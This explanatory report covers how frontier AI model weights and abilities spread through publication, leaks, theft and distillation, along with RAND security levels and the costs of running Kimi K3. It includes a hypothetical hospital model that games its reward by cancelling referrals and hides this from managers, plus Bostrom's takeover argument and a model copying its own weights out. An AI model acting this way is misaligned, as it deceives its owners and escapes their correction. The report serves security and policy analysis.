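# When many actors hold a frontier AI model: copied weights, third-party fine-tuning and competing owners

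## What changes when more than one actor holds a capable AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford, but the finished model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Once a developer publishes that file or loses control of it, companies, governments and criminal groups that could never have built the model can run it on their own machines and retrain it for their own purposes. The best-known argument about AI taking over from humans assumes that a single AI system pulls far ahead of everyone else. Whether that argument still holds when copies spread depends partly on technical facts about what gets copied and partly on what "many actors" means, which isn't obvious.

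### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

The file contains the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, or nodes, arranged in layers, and a large model has billions of weights. Training software adjusts the weights repeatedly, each time moving the model's outputs slightly closer to what the training examples or rewards call for. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. Anyone who has the weights needs only fairly ordinary code and enough computing power to run the model.

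Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, which comes first and takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on new data or rewards, for instance so that the model answers questions helpfully or refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model that a round of fine-tuning starts from is called its base model. The term often means a model that has only been pre-trained, but a finished chatbot can also be a base model.

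Fine-tuning a base model with weights $W$ produces a model with weights $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total change from the further training. If three organisations start from the same $W$ and train separately, they end up with $W + \Delta_1$, $W + \Delta_2$ and $W + \Delta_3$. Each of these models is a derivative of the base model, and together with the base they form a lineage. Much of the disagreement about a world with many AI owners is about how much of a system's behaviour comes from the shared $W$ and how much from its own $\Delta$.

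### Open and closed models

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels at which developers can share a model, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. The line that matters most for the spread of capability is in the middle of that list, where the public can download the weights and the model becomes open-weight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places its critical boundary at the same point. Below that level, models are closed, which means customers may use them through an app, connect their own software to them, or pay the developer to fine-tune a private version, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at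 New York University, compared a closed model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to a helper you take home.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which normally also requires training code, documentation and a permissive licence. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and does not release the training code. Such a licence gives a developer only limited control over how its models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence expressly forbids.

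A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a downloaded model also loses the ability to monitor or limit its use, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, investigate, and shut the model down. Someone else can retrain the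 copy, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, but not everybody can use it, and a government can make it harder to get. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most people download models, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual abusers. An opinion piece, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and argues that anyone who wants to use a dangerous open model must get it from a hosting platform or run it on a large cloud provider's servers, and that a US ban can reach both. This argument has some force for the largest models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes expertise and serious hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly places the misuse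 risk mainly among well-resourced actors, but a ban hinders those actors least. A state with its own data centre and an already saved copy needs neither Hugging Face nor Amazon, and the opinion piece concedes that offshore facilities lie largely beyond US law.

### Four ways in which capability spreads

Publication is one route by which a capable model, or something close to it, reaches new hands. There are four in all:

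- Publication: the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with its Kimi K3.
- Leak: someone to whom the developer gave access passes the weights on without permission, which is the likely story behind the LLaMA files that a 4chan user posted in 2023, when Meta was still reserving that model for approved researchers and others on a short list, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported.
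- Theft: an intruder or a disloyal employee takes weights that the developer is trying to protect, something of which Bengio and colleagues knew no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025.
- Distillation: a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing with over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

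Publication, leak and theft all hand over $W$ itself, with whatever safety training and hidden flaws it contains. Distillation instead produces a different set of weights that reproduces some of the teacher model's abilities, so the resulting model is outside the teacher's lineage. The distiller needs only a customer account. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models under false names. It adds that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible, though the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. The dispute continues, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported new warnings from American developers in September.

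### Three owners of one base model

Suppose a developer publishes a strong base model and three organisations download it.

A hospital firm fine-tunes its copy on patient records to draft clinical notes and manage waiting lists. A military fine-tunes its copy to read intelligence reports and plan operations. Both have a practical reason to want the weights on their own premises. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* names healthcare and national security as sectors whose data are too sensitive to share with an outside company. A criminal group trains the refusals out of its copy and uses it for fraud and for breaking into networks. This part of the example is realistic, since Casper and colleagues cite research that has already found open-weight variants retrained specifically for malicious tasks.

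Each of the three is an owner, which here means the person, company or state whose instructions a system is trained to follow. (The literature also says "principal".) A system is owner-aligned if it tries to do what its owner wants, whether or not that is good. "Alignment" alone doesn't specify whose wishes count. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By that definition, the criminal group's system is aligned with its user and badly misaligned with society. If it empties pension accounts because the group tells it to, it is still owner-aligned.

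A misaligned system pursues goals that its owner did not intend. Suppose the hospital firm rewards its model during fine-tuning whenever the waiting lists get shorter, and the model learns to shorten them by cancelling referrals. If it also learns to keep the cancellations out of the weekly figures, because a manager who noticed would reinstate the patients, it is working against its owner's attempts to correct it. This is a small version of the behaviour that worries people who write about AI takeover. The most respectable owner can therefore have a misaligned system even if the criminals have one that does what they intend.

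### The takeover argument with one AI in it

People who discuss how AI might redistribute power often sort the possible outcomes by how many actors end up dominant. A draft paper co-written by the philosopher Goldstein distinguishes a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do so through cooperation or conflict. The same terms apply when the actors are states or companies. A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. A multipolar world would become unipolar if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all the others together.

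Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the classic statement of the single-actor argument. In outline, someone builds an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Because it is the first of its kind, it is far ahead of every other AI, and it may be able to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage before anyone catches up. It may have goals that no one would endorse, since great ability is no evidence of humane aims if intelligence and final goals can vary independently, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the AI has a reason to disempower the people who could, and its advantage lets it succeed. The result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making, in this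 case an AI with goals of its own.

Copying the weights weakens the premise that one AI has a decisive lead, because a lead depends on what everyone else has. It doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, since the presence of other AIs doesn't improve an AI's goals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its holder dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, a system built on $W$ gains no edge from $W$ over rivals who also hold it. Any decisive edge has to come from something else, such as more chips, a better $\Delta$, or a newer, unpublished model.

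The definition also doesn't specify who gets the advantage. If the military in the example overpowers every rival with the help of a perfectly obedient system, the world is unipolar even though no AI has taken over from its owner.

### Systems, goals and power

"Many actors" can refer to at least three things: the number of AI systems, the number of distinct goals those systems pursue, and how power is divided among whoever pursues those goals. Writers on both sides of the takeover debate tend to treat one as a proxy for the others, but the hospital, the military and the criminals show how much the three can differ.

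| What happens | Systems | Distinct goals | Where power lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version obeys its owner, and the owners have similar resources | 3 | 3 | With three owners, about equally |
| Each version obeys its owner, and the military has nearly all the chips | 3 | 3 | With the military |
| All three versions keep one unwanted goal from the base model and pursue it together | 3 | 1 | With the AIs as a bloc, if their owners cannot stop them |
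| The hospital's version pursues a goal of its own, and the other two obey | 3 | 3, one of which no human chose | With the owners, as long as the hospital can still shut its system down |

Each of these cases has three systems, but everything of political interest changes from one to the next. Goals can also multiply when there is only one system. A hospital, an army and an undetected gang of fraudsters can all use the same closed model through the same interface, each for its own ends, but the developer can cut off any of these users.

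Two systems share a goal, in the sense that matters for a takeover, only if the same state of the world would satisfy both. Two rival hospital firms might train their systems on the same instruction, to increase the firm's income, but the systems would compete for the same patients because "the firm" refers to a different firm in each case. A flaw inherited from $W$ could in principle produce either shared or separate goals. If it gives each derivative the goal of preserving itself, there are as many goals as derivatives, and they may well conflict. If it gives every derivative the goal of making the base model's lineage prevail, there is only one goal.

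Power is harder still to count, because it depends on chips, money, staff, weapons and legal authority as well as on the model, and because it isn't always clear what to treat as one holder. Most arguments treat an army as a single actor, although it consists of many thousands of people with different aims. A workable test is whether the parts could plausibly come into serious conflict. By that test, three AI systems that reliably act together are one actor, even if different companies run them, while a military is several actors if its generals might turn their copies of the model on each other.

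Publishing a model's weights therefore directly increases the number of systems, but affects their goals and power only indirectly. The effect on goals depends on what fine-tuning can change, and the effect on power depends on the resources each owner can bring to the model. Even if thousands of organisations have an AI, that alone doesn't show that no AI could ever take over. The conclusion may be right, but the argument also needs the premises that the systems have different goals and that none is much more powerful than the rest.

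## How do weights and abilities escape a developer that wants to keep them?

Capability also spreads from developers that keep their models closed. Such a developer has to guard the weights while using them all day. Copies are loaded on chips in several data centres, where customers reach the model over the internet and researchers test and retrain it. Even if nobody takes the weights, a competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers or find out how the developer built it, and most defences that protect the weights do little to prevent either.

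### The ways to reach the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the starting point for most discussions of this problem, lists 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct method that could bring someone closer to a developer's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. It kept a method on the list if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for undisclosed cases, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely.

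| Category | Methods | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, from ones with an available fix to ones the vendor has never heard of |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen or guessed passwords, and permissions that someone has illegitimately widened |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, and extra copies of the data with weaker protection |
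| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, stray signals from equipment, and reaching disconnected networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Equipment, code and staff that belong to suppliers |
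| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, and recruits whom a rival places inside the company |

Many of these are independent paths to the same file, so a developer can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. If an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can target that copy instead, however well the developer protects the first.

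RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state trying to stay hidden, but it warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services conduct cyber or physical operations domestically. A developer's own government may be best placed to take its model.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND ranks attackers from OC1 to OC5 by "operational capacity", which combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. It defines each security level by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop, so a system is at SL3 if it can probably stop OC3 attackers.

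| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, a restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
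| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights during computation, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level is defined by the result it should achieve, and the listed measures are RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to achieve it. A company could therefore complete the whole list for a level and still lose its weights to the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5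 operation. They disagreed partly because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public.

The ratings also date from 2024, and the classes assume that skill and staff go together. AI may be weakening that link. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) reports that the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individual attackers has collapsed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells both AI and AI safety. But if the report is even partly right, some criminal groups can now do things that RAND's experts thought only states could do, and a company that has implemented the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer meet the definition of SL3.

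### Why file size and outgoing data matter

The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, which gives the defender an advantage that is rare in computer security. Most secrets are small enough to leave in an email. If a file has $S$ bytes and the connection carries $r$ bits per second, sending it takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds, because each byte has eight bits. Take a model with 700 billion weights stored at two bytes each, which makes 1.4 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes

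$$t = \frac{8 \times 1.4 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 11{,}200 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 3 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes a thousand times as long, about 130 days. An intruder who could have finished overnight now has to go unnoticed for more than four months. If the limit is a physical property of the hardware, it holds even when the intruder controls all the software behind it.

A limit this low is practical only because text takes up so little data. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, or very roughly 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). That would serve about 600 people at once if each received 50 tokens per second. It would be enough for a research team but not for a commercial service with millions of users, unless the developer divided the service into many small units with a separate limit on each. But 100 such units could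 together send out 1.4 terabytes in little more than a day.

RAND describes a heated debate among its experts about this measure. Some considered it incredibly useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to those users. Both camps could be right about different systems, since the arithmetic works out much better for a model that a laboratory uses internally than for a mass-market product.

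A delay also helps only if someone notices the intruder in the meantime. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, which would leave enough time for a 130-day theft. Compressing the copy to a quarter of its size would cut that time to about a month.

The limit also does not protect against someone who carries out a storage drive, a customer or cloud provider that already has an authorised copy, or a government that orders the developer to hand the model over. It does not stop small amounts of information from getting out either. RAND points out that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, in their head.

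### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The response Gupta relays from Anthropic does not deny this. It says that the company has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem requires continued cooperation between companies and governments.

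Anthropic had already conceded the main point of these anonymous accounts, which would be weak evidence on their own because the assessments they describe are unpublished. In August 2026 it published a 186-page Risk Report, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises its security content. The company applies ASL-3, a standard from its own scale of AI Safety Levels that is different from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers, though it can't really check this for its rivals.

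RAND's OC3 includes disgruntled employees as well as outside criminals. A company that doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders therefore meets SL3 only partly at best, so Rosen's harsher wording fits what Anthropic says about itself. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because the only evidence here is the press reports.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, and hardware security keys. The public version of the list withholds caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether a caveat applies to the bandwidth limit. Protection also differs between models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections that covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 was still in wide commercial use at the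 time under the less extensive ASL-2 protections.

The company expects the job to get harder, for reasons that apply to its competitors too. New computing capacity comes from many providers with uneven security, and models improve faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive when a developer checks its customers more strictly or makes its model's answers less useful for training, because copiers then get less from the legitimate service.

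Developers are responding, though it is hard to say how fast. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA. Anthropic plans "moonshot" security projects and intends to complete them before its models reach its threshold for automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3" and doubts that the planned measures will be enough even if the company completes them all.

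### What the top level would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, has since begun to work out how a company could. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) was published as a first draft in March 2026. The task force is planning for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting because those take years to arrange.

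The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated areas for the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must always be present. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them.

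The restrictions would affect researchers' daily work. They couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed. Training across several sites would suffer most. In the simplest form of such training, the sites repeatedly exchange an update containing one number per weight, which makes the update about as large as the model. A transfer limit that makes stealing the model take 130 days would therefore make each exchange take about as long. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving updates on encrypted drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative and concede that distributed training may be infeasible. To keep other research fast, they would allow AI-run experiments outside the enclaves in confined environments.

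A laboratory might accept all this if it were close to fully automating AI research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so disconnecting the model would cost less than it would today. That is plausible for one secret model, but a product that customers reach over the internet can't be disconnected. RAND believed in 2024 that standard methods could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A laboratory might therefore isolate its strongest model and sell a weaker one that a state could still steal. The laboratory would then have an unpublished lead.

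Some requirements may be beyond a private company. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can catch recruits of a foreign service, or whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect long-distance links against states. Encryption looks less reliable than it did when they wrote. Gupta reports that US officials have disclosed AI-developed software that can break some encryption standards, and that the National Security Agency has warned of adversaries collecting encrypted data to read later. Such delayed decryption matters less for weights, because a model that a thief can decrypt only years from now will probably be obsolete.

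A sufficiently capable model might also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat and expect largely the same defences to address it.

### The leaks so far

The two best-known losses of weights were leaks that required nothing like a billion-dollar operation. Meta's LLaMA reached 4chan in 2023. In January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared online and performed surprisingly close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

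Both leaks apparently began with someone the developer had deliberately given the weights to, so a bandwidth limit at the developer's own data centre would not have prevented them. Giving the weights to fewer outsiders and letting the rest use the model through an interface would have helped. RAND's SL3 includes roughly the same restriction for people inside the company.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a competent state would not announce a theft and the developer might not find out. RAND notes that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. People can also gain unauthorised access to a model without touching its weights, as happened at Anthropic. In April 2026, contractors at its data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a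 key to several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic closed the gap on the day it learned of it and said that nobody had accessed any weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A distiller doesn't need to break in. It sends a large number of prompts to the model it wants to imitate, the teacher, and keeps the answers. It then trains a model of its own, the student, to make those answers more probable. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the distiller adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

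$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The expression after the minus sign adds up how likely the student is to produce each token the teacher wrote. Training this way is ordinary fine-tuning on examples from another company's model. An outsider normally has only the text, but a developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it did not write, which carry more information.

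In February 2026, Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy legitimate customer might easily produce that many. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on how often a customer can query a model with the same credentials, but a distiller with thousands of accounts can stay under such a cap, so the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together. Anthropic continued its accusations in September, when it named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories concerned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

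These numbers come from Anthropic, the accuser. It can count accounts and exchanges on its own service, but it can't see its competitors' training runs. Its evidence is therefore stronger on how much material somebody collected than on how much that material contributed to a particular rival model.

Anthropic's newer defences try to make the collected text less useful for training. A student model learns more from the teacher's working than from its final answers alone, so Anthropic has shown summaries of its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. In 2026 it began to condense the remarks a model makes between actions, such as running a program or a search. When a remark is between 50 and 500 tokens long, a smaller model replaces it with a shorter paraphrase before the customer sees it.

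To test this, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its service and measured how much they improved. According to the blog post on the August report, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattack tasks, while the results in biology were mixed. At that stage the defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers around 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks. A transcript may contain many exchanges, so this threshold isn't directly comparable with the 16 million exchanges, but it suggests that an attacker could still gather enough transcripts to be useful even if most of a large campaign were blocked.

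### Leaked research ideas

Someone who wants to catch up with a frontier developer may benefit more from knowing how it trains its models than from having a copy of one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems, such as ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

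At that rate, $m$ months of progress cut the required computing power by a factor of $2^{m/8}$. Two years of progress would let a laboratory match an older result with an eighth of the chips. A spy would gain less in practice, because the historical rate includes ideas that researchers published openly. Stolen ideas help a competitor only if it hasn't already read them or worked them out itself.

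Ideas are much harder to protect than weights. A 10-kilobyte note that explains a training method crosses the 1-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and a person can also explain the method aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted considered gathering intelligence from people and other non-cyber routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Employees can also reveal an idea by accident, in a conference talk or a casual chat.

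The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that fewer people and machines hold the full picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels that parallel RAND's levels for weights. The lowest two mostly require good security habits. The upper two might include shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Those restrictions conflict with how researchers usually work, and people who aren't allowed to discuss a method with colleagues are less likely to improve it. Weights can be protected with less disruption because a developer can put them behind a narrow interface, which it can't do with what its staff know.

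### What a copier gets and what it lacks

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen weights | The whole model as it stood that day, including abilities the developer restricts | Enough chips to run it, and a way to build or obtain later versions |
| Distillation | Part of the teacher's behaviour, mainly in the areas it asked about | A capable base model, training hardware, and new exchanges whenever the teacher improves |
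| Leaked research ideas | Methods it can reuse in every later model | Data, chips, engineers and time for a training run |

Stealing the weights gives the fastest result. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for the computing power to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with it. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief may also escape controls that were never part of the model. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the public product, would therefore also have Mythos 5.

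But a stolen model falls behind as the developer builds better ones. The thief can fine-tune it, but may struggle to produce the next generation without the original data and methods. Its value to the thief also depends on what is available for free. If an open-weight model is only a few months behind, the thief gains those few months plus whatever the developer had kept from the public. A state that has stolen both weights and research ideas is in a stronger position, because it can use the model at once while it trains a successor. It still needs a large supply of advanced chips for that training, which is why governments that worry about copying also try to control hardware exports.

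## How many actors can run and retrain a model near the frontier?

Anyone who obtains a model's weights, whether by theft or legal download, still needs chips to run them. The number of actors who can use a published model therefore depends on what they want to do with it. Millions of people could download a model near the frontier, but far fewer organisations can run it at scale (for thousands of users or tasks at once), and fewer still can retrain it heavily.

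Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and scores close to those of the leading American models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the card reports 67.5 for K3, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's public leaderboard lists K3 at 67.3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 a step lower, level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*.

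### Downloading it

At 4 bits per weight, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the published package as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at

$$\frac{8 \times 1.56 \times 10^{12}}{2.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 4.5 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, MXFP4, which stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. The rest comes from layers that don't use the format. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, lists 16-bit weights for the model's dense layers and 4-bit weights for its "experts", the specialised blocks that hold most of the model's weights.

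A 2-terabyte drive can hold all the model's files, and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about three and a half hours. Lack of interest keeps more actors from having a copy than lack of money does.

Moonshot AI's custom licence for Kimi K3 keeps few people from using the model. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that the clause also covers companies that sell fine-tuning, but not products that contain the model as a feature. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot AI therefore has some legal control over the large hosts and very little over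 an organisation that runs K3 for itself.

### Running it

Large models run on accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, each with its own fast memory. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves much computation. But all the weights still have to be loaded into memory, because the next token may need different experts.

With 80 gigabytes per accelerator, 1.4 terabytes would need at least 18 accelerators, and the real package needs at least 20. In practice, operators usually need more because they split each layer evenly across the chips, so the number of chips has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168. Neither 18 nor 20 divides 96, and 24 divides 96 but not 7,168. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) concludes that 32 is the only arrangement that fits on 80-gigabyte cards. The surplus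 memory is useful because the model also needs working memory for each conversation.

SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to a widely used program for running models, gives a recommended number for each type of accelerator. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median on-demand rents for November 2026. Together they show what one running copy costs:

| Nvidia accelerator | Number for one copy | Rent per accelerator-hour | Rent for the set per hour | Rent per month (730 hours) |
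|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | $3.92 | $125 | $92,000 |
| H200 | 16 | $4.61 | $74 | $54,000 |
| B200 | 16 | $7.99 | $128 | $93,000 |
| B300 | 8 | $9.32 | $75 | $54,000 |

Customers who commit for longer pay less. The median reserved rate for a B300 was $5.02, which would bring the monthly rent to about $29,000, although the two medians come from different sets of providers. Storage, networking and staff may cost extra.

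A listed price also doesn't guarantee that the chips are available to rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings and 30% of H100 listings, and the stock status of many others was unknown. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, analysts who help AI laboratories find capacity compare renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". SGLang also has recipes for running K3 without Nvidia chips, on either eight AMD accelerators or 32 Huawei Ascend cards, though it hasn't finished verifying them. A buyer cut off from American chips may therefore still be able to run K3 on the Huawei cards.

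Most large companies, research universities and government ministries could afford one copy at $54,000 a month, and so could a successful criminal group. That is probably tens of thousands of organisations, if they can find the hardware and people who know how to use it. The hospital firm from the earlier example could afford a copy to draft its clinical notes.

A single copy produces few tokens for the money, though. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page ran K3 on 16 H200s. With 54 requests at once, the system produced about 147 tokens per second in total, or roughly 530,000 an hour. At Sarı's prices that comes to about $140 per million tokens, while Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens. The comparison is a little unfair to the user, because throughput was still rising at 54 requests and the older H200 chips don't natively support the 4-bit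 format. But it explains why small operators struggle to compete with large hosts. Northflank, a company that helps customers deploy models, reports that Moonshot AI recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use.

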